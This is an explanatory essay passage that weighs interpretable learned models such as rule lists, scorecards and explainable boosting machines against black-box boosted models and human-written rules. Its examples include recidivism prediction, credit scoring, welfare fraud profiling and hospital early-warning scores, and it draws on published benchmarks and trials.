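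A large Rashomon set makes a simple, accurate model likely, but does not guarantee one. Suppose an outcome occurs only when an odd number of ten yes-or-no facts are true. A decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to represent this pattern, and curves and pair tables can't represent it at all. Millions of complicated models could fit such data well, and none of them might be readable. Real data seldom look like that, but modeling the bicycle rentals that Yang and colleagues studied did require pairs of features. More data can also reveal differences between models that a small test could not detect. Rudin presents the argument as a theory that would explain past successes and accepts that a simple model may exist but be hard to find.

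### Rule lists and scorecards learned from data

CORELS, an algorithm from Rudin's research group, searches for an ordered list of rules that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the price of an extra rule. At 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS discards many lists at once. Suppose it has already found a list with a total of 0.33, and the first two rules of another list misclassify 32 percent of the cases. Their total is already 0.34. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because they apply only to cases that the first two leave undecided, so CORELS can skip every list that begins with those two rules. On records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute:

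- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the list's true and false positive rates on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can also see what is objectionable about the list. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offenses. It treats a 23-year-old with three prior offenses differently from a 24-year-old with the same number, and it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A defense lawyer could raise all of this in court without an expert witness. The list is "optimal" only for those records, that value of λ and the conditions that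 CORELS was allowed to combine, so it may not be the best list for next year's defendants.

RiskSLIM, also from Rudin's group, learns scorecards that give each feature a whole number of points from −10 to 10. It minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for each feature with nonzero points. With 20 features there are more than 10^26 possible cards, but specialized optimization software can find the best card, or one close to it, within minutes. Rudin describes a physician who spent months trying to build a card by hand, adding and removing features and rounding their weights.

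One RiskSLIM scorecard predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for prior arrests under local ordinances and one for release at age 18 to 24. It subtracts one point for release at age 40 or over.

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

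Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − points)). The card is a logistic regression whose points people can add up in their heads. For one item to matter only when another is present, the designer has to add that combination as a feature.

Experts can also control the form of a learned rule. In *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, Hong and Chen (2026) let experts specify which group of features the algorithm may use at each step, for example blood tests before symptoms. The algorithm then finds a single rule that maximizes the number of cases covered minus w times the number covered wrongly. The expert chooses w, and so decides openly how bad a false alarm is. If w is 5, a rule that covers 40 cases and is wrong about 4 scores 20, and beats one that covers 60 and is wrong about 10, which scores 10.

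### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses boosting but restricts which features each tree can use. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) describe the training in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. The algorithm fits a small tree to the current errors using only one feature, such as income, updates the errors, and then fits another tree using only the next feature. It cycles through all the features up to ten thousand times, with a learning rate low enough that their order hardly matters. It then adds up the income trees to make one curve for income, and does the same for every other feature. It can combine selected pairs of features into tables in a similar way.

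The result has the same form as the curves and tables that Yang and colleagues obtained from shallow trees. An EBM has that form from the start, and its designer can limit the number of pairs.

Pair tables are easy to misread because each one is only a correction that the model adds to the separate curves for its two features. A reader has to add all three parts before concluding who is riskier. Schwartz and colleagues trained an EBM on loans from the lending platform Lending Club. From its table for loan amount and income, they concluded that the model considered people with high incomes and small loans more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans, which defies financial sense. But a high value in the table may mean only that the two curves together had put the risk too low, and the curves pointed in sensible directions. Schwartz and colleagues also found that using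 up to nine pairs improved F1, a measure that combines missed defaults and false alarms, by at most 0.4 percent. They suggest that lenders could sometimes leave pairs out.

### Extracting a few rules from many trees

A modeler can also train a large boosted model and then keep only a few of its rules. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predict household income from an American social survey with 4,000 respondents. Their boosted model has 500 trees of depth 6, or 32,000 rules. Their algorithm chooses which rules to keep, where each one ends and what new weight it gets, in order to minimize prediction error within a limit on the number of rules. It can end a rule partway down a tree, so it shortens rules as well as discarding them.

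A single tree with four rules reached an R² of 0.28, the boosted model 0.55 and ten extracted rules 0.50. The ten rules recovered about four fifths of the boosted model's advantage over the single tree. On another dataset, accuracy rose quickly up to 16 rules and very little after that. The ten rules are a new model rather than an explanation of the old one. If an agency keeps using the 500-tree boosted model to make decisions and offers the ten rules as an explanation, Rudin's objection to imitations applies.

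### Counting what a reviewer must read

Krishnamoorthy's audit load, a count of conditions, can be used to compare such models. The load of a whole model includes the conditions on every path to a leaf, plus any features the model uses directly. For a single prediction, only the conditions that apply to that case count. The hospital's written rule has a load of 2. The hospital's three trees have 2, 5 and 5 conditions, for a total load of 12. The prediction for the patient aged 70 with a rate of 26 and a saturation of 93 uses 5 of those conditions.

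Krishnamoorthy used the measure to test a new method, RPTE, which grows at most ten trees and allows each original feature in only one of them. Under that rule, the hospital's model could not use respiratory rate in two trees at different thresholds. RPTE then discards the leaf values and fits new ones for all the trees together, setting many to zero. Features that no tree uses can enter the sum directly.

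The test covered twelve datasets, each with 87 to 11,500 cases and 3 to 178 features. Krishnamoorthy split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated the procedure three times. Krishnamoorthy allowed eight possible settings for each method and measured accuracy by AUC.

| Method | Mean AUC | Conditions in whole model, mean | Conditions in whole model, median | Conditions per prediction, mean |
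|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPTE | 0.830 | 72 | 37 | 30.0 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 | 68 | 78.1 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 | 514 | 28.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 1,034 | 279.2 |
| LightGBM | 0.836 | 3,244 | 1,245 | 317.5 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 | 4,844 | 341.7 |

RPTE used fewer conditions than XGBoost on every dataset, from 9 times fewer on South African heart disease data to 87 times fewer on a dataset called corral. It was significantly less accurate than XGBoost and the EBM, but its differences in accuracy from the other three methods could be due to chance. A stricter version, which never lets two parts of the model share a feature, lost a further 1.8 points of AUC. RuleFit was about as accurate as RPTE and had almost as few conditions, so RPTE's main advantage over RuleFit is that fewer conditions apply to each prediction.

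Ten of the twelve datasets have fewer than 500 cases, so the results for each are noisy. Every method did worse than chance on one dataset, which has records of 88 surgical patients. Some conditions are also much harder to understand than others. One RPTE rule for heart disease includes the condition that resting blood pressure multiplied by a code for a scan result exceeds 290. This adds only one condition to the audit load, but few cardiologists could say what it means. Krishnamoorthy calls for studies with experts.

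The EBMs had surprisingly many conditions. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the EBM had 12,593, or about 22 for each of the 569 patients, compared with 1,478 for XGBoost and 46 for RPTE. On brain recordings with 178 features, the EBM had 145,155, almost three times as many as the random forest. The counts are this high because each EBM curve is made up of many small steps, and Krishnamoorthy counts every one.

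People read an EBM by looking at its plots, and a curve that rises smoothly through 300 steps takes only a moment to understand. The 12,593 conditions are therefore a poor reason to call an EBM less readable than XGBoost. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) also warns that such units are not equally expressive in different kinds of model, because an EBM's many entries give it finer detail. To explain one prediction, a reviewer needs about 29 conditions for an average EBM and 279 for XGBoost, and each of the 29 is a value on a plot.

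Still, people can read an EBM only one part at a time. A reviewer can check a single decision or curve, but nobody can keep 178 curves in mind, and a quick look at a plot could miss a narrow step that affects a few patients. Whether people can read a model therefore depends more on how many curves and tables it has than on whether it is an EBM, like the one Amsterdam built for welfare applications. Designers can often reduce that number. For Lending Club loans, Schwartz and colleagues cut the features from 87 to 10 with little loss of accuracy.

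### What readability costs in accuracy

In Krishnamoorthy's test, the EBM beat XGBoost on nine of the twelve datasets, tied on one and lost on two. Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The EBM had an AUC of 0.674, XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. None of the models predicted default well, and the team did not tune them extensively.

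A much larger health study also found no loss of accuracy from using a readable model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had already had a heart attack. The EBM and XGBoost both had an AUC of 0.8430, and the best of ten models reached 0.8440. When each model's threshold was set to catch about 85 percent of the people with a past heart attack, the EBM and XGBoost both correctly ruled out 67.9 percent of the others, so the readable EBM raised no more false alarms than XGBoost.

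The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier models on this survey had used a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models that remained. Rudin reports a similar result from a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. Algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve performance significantly.

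Broader benchmarks are less favorable to EBMs. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods with Elo ratings. *Position* (2026) lists TabArena's 51 datasets as 30 yes-or-no tasks, 8 tasks with more than two classes and 13 that predict a number. After tuning and combining several versions of each model, the EBM was rated 1292, XGBoost 1446 and LightGBM 1532. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. By the same formula, XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 71 percent of datasets and LightGBM on about 80 percent.

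Elo counts wins regardless of margin, so TabArena also reports how each method's error compares with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14.4 percent lower than the EBM's and 9.1 percent lower than XGBoost's. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.850 on some dataset, which is an error of 0.150. If both averages applied there, the best method would have an AUC of about 0.872 and XGBoost about 0.859. Using an EBM instead of XGBoost would then lower AUC by roughly 0.01. This is only an illustration, because the averages also include tasks with other error measures.

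Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. In a leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), an EBM was rated 1,191.5, slightly above LightGBM at 1,183.8, with both on default settings. Boosted trees seem to gain more than EBMs from careful tuning, and the comparisons by Krishnamoorthy and by Schwartz and colleagues involved little tuning. An agency without the staff to tune a boosted model may lose nothing by choosing an EBM.

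Very short rule sets cost more. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, compared methods on 40 datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their compact rule set | 76.9% | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| Their version with rules that add up | 78.0% | 32.3 | 1.3 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 80.7% | 39.8 | 5.8 |
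| Longer learned rule set (RRL) | 82.3% | 99.9 | 8.4 |
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | – | – |
| Gradient boosting | 83.9% | – | – |
| Random forest | 85.9% | – | – |

The compact rules were 7 points less accurate than gradient boosting. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the rules' coarse inputs, which describe every numerical feature as low, medium or high. But a neural network with the same inputs reached 83.3 percent accuracy, so most of the loss must come from limiting the rules or from the way the algorithm learns them. Logistic regression, which people can read as a short weighted sum, was within 2 points of gradient boosting.

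Rudin's claim that accuracy and readability need not conflict therefore holds up well for EBMs, but less well for a dozen short rules. An agency also cannot easily know in advance which readable method will work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at classification, and dataset features such as size did not predict which method would do best. An agency therefore has to try several, and the methods that search for very small models take longer to train.

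None of these results compares an EBM with a hospital alarm such as eCART. Boosted trees clearly beat the NEWS scorecard as hospital alarms, but people chose the points in NEWS. A learned scorecard or an EBM with eCART's inputs might close much of that gap, but Edelson and colleagues didn't test this in their comparison.

### Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate choice

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, complicate the case for accepting opacity in return for accuracy. They train in advance on a very large number of tables, then predict new cases using a new table's past cases as context, without retraining. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that one of them, TabPFN, scored an average of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *TabTune* (2025) reports that these models are usually 2 to 4 points more accurate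 than boosted trees.

These foundation models are neural networks with no thresholds or leaf values to inspect. Someone who prefers XGBoost to an EBM purely because it is more accurate should, by the same reasoning, prefer a foundation model to XGBoost. If they stay with XGBoost because an auditor can trace its decisions, they have accepted some loss of accuracy for traceability, and have to explain why an EBM's readability does not justify losing a little more. There are also practical reasons to avoid foundation models. In the heart attack study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the strongest foundation model took about 19 minutes and had an AUC only 0.001 higher.

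### When a small gap matters

AUC averages a model's performance over all possible thresholds, but a hospital uses only one threshold. Suppose staff can tolerate false alarms for 10 percent of the patients who stay well. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, a model with an AUC of 0.85 catches 57.3 percent of deteriorations at that rate, and one with an AUC of 0.86 catches 59.7 percent. The better model therefore catches 24 more of every 1,000 patients who deteriorate. That improvement might justify a less readable model if early treatment helps those patients and the improvement persists on data from another hospital.

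Real scores don't follow such neat curves. A model with a lower AUC can even do better at the threshold a hospital uses, because it may rank the highest-scoring patients more accurately. A hospital choosing between an EBM and XGBoost should therefore compare missed cases at the number of alarms its staff can handle. A welfare office that can investigate only 500 people should compare how many of the 500 people each model selects turn out to have broken the rules. A small difference in AUC that comes from a few hundred test cases, or disappears the following year, is not a good reason to give up readability.

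Readability can also help people correct a model. In the heart attack study, a single threshold caught 89.0 percent of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4 percent of women's. The EBM's tables showed that sex affected the score through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. Bin Tareaf and colleagues edited those parts and adjusted the starting value for each sex, which reduced the gap in detection to about 1 percentage point. The EBM made the cause of the gap easier to see, and its edits could be logged and reversed. But setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap just as far in XGBoost, an opaque model.

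### Who has to prove that a black box is necessary

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organization should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the organization must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that this would almost always rule out black boxes. Such a proof is close to impossible because, although CORELS can show that no rule list built from a given set of conditions fits the training data better than the one it found, nobody can search every kind of model that a person might find readable. Rudin also makes a weaker proposal that seems more practical, under which anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. Regulators could then see how much accuracy the black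 box added, although a vendor could still make the readable model look bad by building it carelessly.

A large Rashomon set is also awkward for advocates of readable models, because several readable models may fit equally well and give different reasons. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models such as EBMs can predict about equally well while their curves look very different. Krishnamoorthy found hundreds of such cases in the breast cancer data by comparing rules learned from different parts of it. In one pair, 98.7 percent of the patients covered by either rule were covered by both. One rule used the variation in the radius of the cell nuclei, while the other used the variation in their area and a product of two further measurements. A patient could therefore receive the same prediction from either model for different reasons. Each reason would be faithful to its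 model, and the data would give a clinic no strong grounds for preferring one. Somebody has to choose between the models, and a learned model does not record who chose it or why.

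## The case for rules written and documented by people

Advocates of written rules start from that missing record. If the invented hospital documents its rules well, it can show anyone who asks why it flags patients at a respiratory rate of 25 a page listing who chose that number, what evidence they used, when the rule took effect and which rule it replaced. When a boosted tree makes a cut at 25, there is no author to question. With the documented rule, if a patient with a rate of 24 dies unnoticed, the family knows whom to question and about which decision.

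With a written rule, somebody can answer for each number. A committee can take responsibility for a boosted model as a whole, but its members can't defend several thousand thresholds one by one, so in practice they answer for the choice to use the model and for its error rates.

### What a documented rule makes possible

The NEWS scorecard comes close to this ideal because doctors who dislike it can find out who wrote it, when it changed and which patients the changes were for. According to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, the Royal College of Physicians developed it in 2012 because British hospitals were using slightly different scorecards. In 2017 the college introduced NEWS2, which adds points for new confusion and a separate oxygen scale for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, whose lungs do not clear enough carbon dioxide. NHS England requires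 acute hospitals and ambulance services to use NEWS2.

The college also gave a reason for excluding age, which critics can dispute. Older patients are more likely to die, but adding age barely improved the AUC. *One Score Fits All?* objects that this ignored calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match actual rates, and that the test treated age only as under or over 65. The boosted model eCART does use age. Churpek and colleagues gave the algorithm all 97 features without selecting among them, because selection can make tree-based models less accurate. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but it provides no specific reason for using age that critics could dispute.

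An agency can also publish a written rule before applying it to anyone, as administrative law often requires for regulations. People can object to the draft and later compare each condition with the statute behind it. Suppose the law grants a supplement to people who live alone, and the agency flags claims from addresses with two or more adults. That condition is relevant to eligibility. If the agency also flags everyone who moved house in the past year, a claimant can argue in court that moving has nothing to do with living alone, and the court can strike out that condition and leave the other in force. Removing one feature from a boosted model usually means retraining it, because the algorithm chose the other leaf values with that feature present.

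Safety engineers have a similar practice called traceability. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the hospital's rule (flag if the rate is at least 25 or saturation is at most 91), three test patients are enough to show this: one with a rate of 20 and a saturation of 96, another with 26 and 96, and a third with 20 and 90. Further tests at exactly 25 and 91 would catch mistakes such as typing "below 91" instead of "at most 91". An engineer can also test every leaf of a boosted model, but no requirement specifies what each leaf's value should be.

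A written rule is also easy to correct. Lowering the rate threshold from 25 to 24 adds only patients with a rate of 24 and a saturation above 91, and staff can count them in last year's records before deciding on the change. Retraining a boosted model can change any patient's score. Written rules have less of an advantage over readable learned models, since a team can edit an EBM's curves by hand.

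A documented rule can still be wrong. Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch fraud scorecard all ran on written rules and did serious harm. Documentation makes it easier to find a bad rule and the person who must fix it, if the agency records the right things.

### A rule-based entry in the Dutch algorithm register

SVB, the Dutch agency that pays state pensions and child benefit, has used risk profiles since 2017 to choose whose payments to check. Its entry in the government's public algorithm register, *Prevention & enforcement*, lists the technical design as "Decision tree (rule-based)". Such entries matter more for written rules because the EU's definition of an AI system excludes systems whose rules were defined only by people.

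The entry describes the procedure and lists the benefit laws that SVB enforces and the article that permits the use of data. Lawyers check each profile before use, and it also undergoes an ethical test and a check for discriminatory elements. SVB doesn't select on nationality, ethnic origin, gender or medical characteristics, and it uses age only where it finds an objective justification. Staff investigate a random sample of the people who match a profile, and a separate team decides what happens to the benefit.

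The entry also gives examples of the criteria, including the number of people registered at an address, having a correspondence address, being married and having a partner abroad. But readers can't reconstruct any profile from it, because it gives no thresholds, such as how many people at an address are too many, and doesn't show which criteria SVB combines or whether it joins them with "and" or "or". It also leaves out who wrote the profiles, when they were changed, what share of checks found an error and why each criterion was chosen. A likely reason for counting people at an address is that a pensioner who lives alone gets a higher Dutch state pension than one who shares a household, but readers have to infer this.

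An auditor could question two details. SVB lists a data protection impact assessment but elsewhere in the entry describes it as "still to come". It also says that profiles are almost always based on behavior, such as moving house, and not on personal characteristics. But being married is hard to describe as behavior, and having a partner abroad is probably more common among immigrants, so a claimant might reasonably want to contest it. The best argument for written rules is that people can challenge them clause by clause, which is impossible here because SVB has not published the clauses.

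### Rules that contradict or repeat one another

Rules that are clear one at a time can be unclear together. Suppose the hospital replaces its rule with these three:

1. Flag a patient whose respiratory rate is at least 25.
2. Flag a patient whose saturation is at most 91 and whose rate is below 25.
3. Do not flag a patient with chronic lung disease whose saturation is between 88 and 92.

A patient with lung disease, a respiratory rate of 28 and an oxygen saturation of 90% matches rules 1 and 3, which give opposite answers. Rule 2's condition that the rate be below 25 is redundant, because rule 1 already flags everyone at 25 or more. A patient flagged under rule 2 might think their low respiratory rate counted against them, though a higher rate would have led to the same result.

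Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, studied two faults in rule sets, conflicting rules and redundant conditions. They prove that when a rule set has neither, the conditions of the rule that applied are a sufficient reason for the decision, meaning that they guarantee it whatever the other inputs are and none of them is superfluous. A person can then read the explanation directly from the rule. When either fault is present, the rule's conditions may not be a correct explanation, and finding one may require a difficult computation.

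In rule sets from Orange, a data-mining program, about half of all pairs of rules with different answers could apply to the same case and so contradict each other. In sets from Boomer, which learns rules by boosting, the figure was 99 percent. This is not surprising, because Boomer is designed to combine many rules for each case. Decision trees can't contradict themselves, because each case follows only one path, but they can contain redundant conditions. Siala and colleagues found at least one condition made redundant by other rules in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used library. In those trees, about a third of the conditions were redundant when tested one at a time.

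All these rule sets came from algorithms, so the percentages do not show how often rules written by people have the same faults. A committee usually writes fewer rules and may notice a conflict that a learning algorithm is not designed to avoid. But agencies amend rules over many years, and the person who adds an exception may not have read everything it affects. The same definitions of conflict and redundancy apply to both kinds of rules, and the same checks work on both. Siala and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether any possible case satisfies two conflicting rules. For the Orange rule sets whose checks finished within an hour, this took 76 seconds on average, and the sets had an average of 175 rules. One more query shows whether any case falls outside every rule. An agency could run these checks before publishing a rule set.

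### Exceptions and the order of rules

Once a conflict is found, someone has to resolve it, usually by deciding which rule takes precedence. If the hospital puts rule 3 first, its staff get no alert for the lung patient breathing 28 times a minute. If it puts rule 1 first, then rule 3, then rule 2, that patient sets off an alert, but a lung patient with a rate of 20 and a saturation of 90 does not. Changing the order changes the decision boundary even though the wording of the rules stays the same. The documentation therefore needs to record who chose the order and why, as it does for the thresholds.

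NEWS2's special oxygen scale is a real example of such an exception, and a clinician must decide at the time whether it applies to a patient. Churpek and colleagues left NEWS2 out of their comparison for that reason. Edelson and colleagues included it but had to replace the clinician's choice with a rule of their own. They used the ordinary scale until a blood test showed high carbon dioxide in a patient receiving extra oxygen, then the special scale until discharge. Two careful readers of the same published card could therefore give the same patient different scores.

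The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 200 form 19,900. In an ordered list, a new rule near the top can change which cases every later rule covers. Siala and colleagues point out that finding a minimal sufficient reason in such a list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list.

Sirocchi and Verda (2025) say in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* that clinical rule sets often contain hundreds of rules, and they propose a feature-importance score to help people understand these sets. Verda works for Rulex, which sells rule-learning software, and the paper's examples come from learned rules. Still, an agency that needs a feature ranking to understand its own rule book has lost much of its advantage over an agency with a boosted model.

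### What a simple rule can cost

Short rules avoid most of this confusion, but they ignore differences between people. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues that this can make decisions both less accurate and less fair. In the paper's model, a decision-maker ranks applicants and accepts a fixed share of them. Each applicant has a set of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Efficiency is the average true value of the people accepted, such as their chance of repaying a loan, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

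A simple rule, such as a short decision tree, sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that another ranking always exists that is at least as good on both efficiency and equity at every acceptance rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. They show that it is always possible to take either disadvantaged people who are above their cell's average or advantaged people who are below it, and rank them separately.

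In a hypothetical example, 100 applicants all meet a lender's written income rule, but the lender has money for 80 loans. Half the applicants have savings and a 95 percent chance of repaying, while the rest have a 75 percent chance. Forty of the 60 advantaged applicants have savings, compared with 10 of the 40 disadvantaged applicants.

| How the lender chooses 80 people | Expected repayment | Disadvantaged share |
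|---|---|---|
| Income rule only, then a random draw | 85.0% | 40% |
| Applicants with savings first | 87.5% | 35% |
| Advantaged group first, savings ignored | 86.3% | 25% |
| Advantaged applicants without savings last | 87.5% | 50% |

The last method beats the simple rule on both measures, as the theorem predicts, but only by using group membership to help the disadvantaged group. Adding savings alone improves repayment but reduces equity. A lender that replaced its written rule with an accurate boosted model that ignored group membership could therefore end up with fewer disadvantaged borrowers. The theorem shows that a better ranking exists, but ordinary learning algorithms are not designed to find it.

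Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification creates an incentive to discriminate. If the lender knows who has savings, knowing the group adds nothing. Under the income rule alone, advantaged applicants repay 88.3 percent of the time and disadvantaged ones 80 percent, so a lender that cares only about repayment gains by favoring the advantaged group. In another example, people qualify for a job if they have at least two of three skills. Each advantaged person has each skill with probability 0.9, and each disadvantaged person with probability 0.1. If the groups are the same size and an employer hires half of all applicants using a single fact, 97.2 percent of hires are qualified when the employer selects the advantaged group, compared with 91.0 percent when it selects people with one particular skill, even though group membership itself has no effect on anyone's qualifications.

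Kleinberg and Mullainathan link this to a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers began to use race as a substitute for the missing information.

The proofs assume that group membership has no effect on true value once all the features are known, that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people rises with true value, and that each cell's value is its true average. A committee may not meet the last assumption, because it can set points or thresholds for other reasons. The theorem does not directly cover NEWS, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave scorecards that add up points as an open question. It does cover short learned trees, so it is an objection to simplicity rather than to human authorship. People who write a rule can add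 an exception for a group it treats badly, as the Royal College did for one group of patients in NEWS2, though each exception makes the rule longer.

### Gaming a published threshold

Publishing a rule also tells people how to avoid it. If a welfare agency investigates addresses with four or more registered adults, someone hiding a household member has a reason to register only three. Agencies often give this as a reason for keeping thresholds secret.

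The danger of people gaming a published rule depends on the features it uses. Hospital patients gain nothing by disguising their breathing. A loan applicant who pays off a debt to satisfy a rule has become a better risk, so the rule has done some good. Gaming is harmful when people can easily change the record without changing the facts behind it, as with a registered address. An agency that publishes such a rule can also check a random sample of the people the rule doesn't flag. Evaders would still risk discovery, and the agency would learn how many errors the rule misses.

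Advocates of written rules also reply that the government owes people this openness even if some of them exploit it. Claimants can't contest a condition they have never seen, and secrecy also shields mistaken thresholds from challenge. Full publication is easiest to defend for rules that decide benefits, since people need to know what the law requires of them. For rules that only choose whom to check, the agency might publish the criteria and reasons and show the exact thresholds to a court or an independent auditor. This would provide less accountability than full publication, but much more than SVB's entry. People can also game a boosted model if they obtain the file, by searching it for changes that get them past the threshold.

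### Hand-built scores against a boosted model

Hospitals offer the best evidence on how much less accurate written rules are. Edelson and colleagues compared NEWS and eCART using adult stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between March 2019 and November 2023. They also tested the Epic Deterioration Index, two more public scorecards (MEWS and NEWS2) and another proprietary AI score, the Rothman Index. In 16,693 stays (4.6 percent), the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. To compute AUC, the team repeatedly drew one random moment from each stay and checked whether deterioration followed within 24 hours.

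To compare alarms fairly, the researchers set each score's high-risk threshold so that it raised no alarm at about the same proportion of uneventful moments as NEWS does at 7 points.

| Score | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
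| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

At this threshold, eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorating patients than NEWS and set off alerts in 4,809 fewer stays. At the lower threshold, where the two caught almost equal numbers, NEWS gave a median warning of 31 hours, compared with 22 for eCART. But only 9.5 percent of NEWS scores above that threshold preceded a deterioration within a day, compared with 17.3 percent for eCART. Staff responding to every such score would therefore make about eleven assessments per deterioration with NEWS and six with eCART.

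eCART's advantage comes partly from having many more inputs, including the highest respiratory rate and lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other scores uses. A committee could add those to a scorecard. Churpek and colleagues compared scores on 1.77 million admissions at 21 hospitals. NEWS had an AUC of 0.766, an older eCART that used logistic regression had 0.775, and eCARTv5 had 0.834. Fitting weights to data in the older version therefore gained little over the Royal College's points in NEWS, and most of the improvement came with boosting and a newer set of inputs. In a prospective test on 205,946 later admissions, eCARTv5 had an AUC of 0.828 and NEWS had 0.767.

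NEWS is inaccurate despite its documentation. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, NEWS2 is based on expert opinion, omits frailty and laboratory results, and produces many false alarms. The 2017 revision of NEWS hardly changed the AUC at Yale, although the overall figure could hide a benefit for the few patients the new oxygen scale was meant to help.

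Better predictions don't necessarily save lives. According to *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, NEWS and NEWS2 have reduced mortality. But *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* reports that systematic reviews and randomized trials have found no clear benefit from NEWS or similar scores. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the randomized trials up to July 2026. Compared with standard care, the odds of death were 0.91 times as high with rule-based alerts (95 percent credible interval 0.35 to 2.30) and 1.22 times as high with predictive models (0.61 to 2.31). Both ranges include large benefits and large harms. No trial had compared the two directly, and Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in every comparison very low.

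One large trial of a learned score did find fewer deaths. CONCERN uses machine learning on nurses' records, and its developers tested it in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in units with the system and 0.95 percent in the others. The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it does not show that CONCERN would beat a well-run written score. Yin and colleagues left the trial out of their main analysis because it included intensive care units. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the nurse scientist Sarah Rossetti says that CONCERN would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

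How hospital staff respond to an alert may matter more than which score triggers it. The Epic Deterioration Index did worse than NEWS at Yale. Yet *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after 11 hospitals began sending Epic's alerts to rapid response teams. The study compared periods before and after the change without randomizing, so other changes in care may explain part of the fall. A hospital can be fairly confident that eCART will raise fewer false alarms than NEWS, but there is no good evidence yet about which would save more patients.

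### Written policies that a learned model applies

AI companies combine written and learned rules when they screen what people ask chatbots and what chatbots answer. Nobody can list every dangerous question as an if-then rule, so people write a policy in ordinary language and a learned model applies it.

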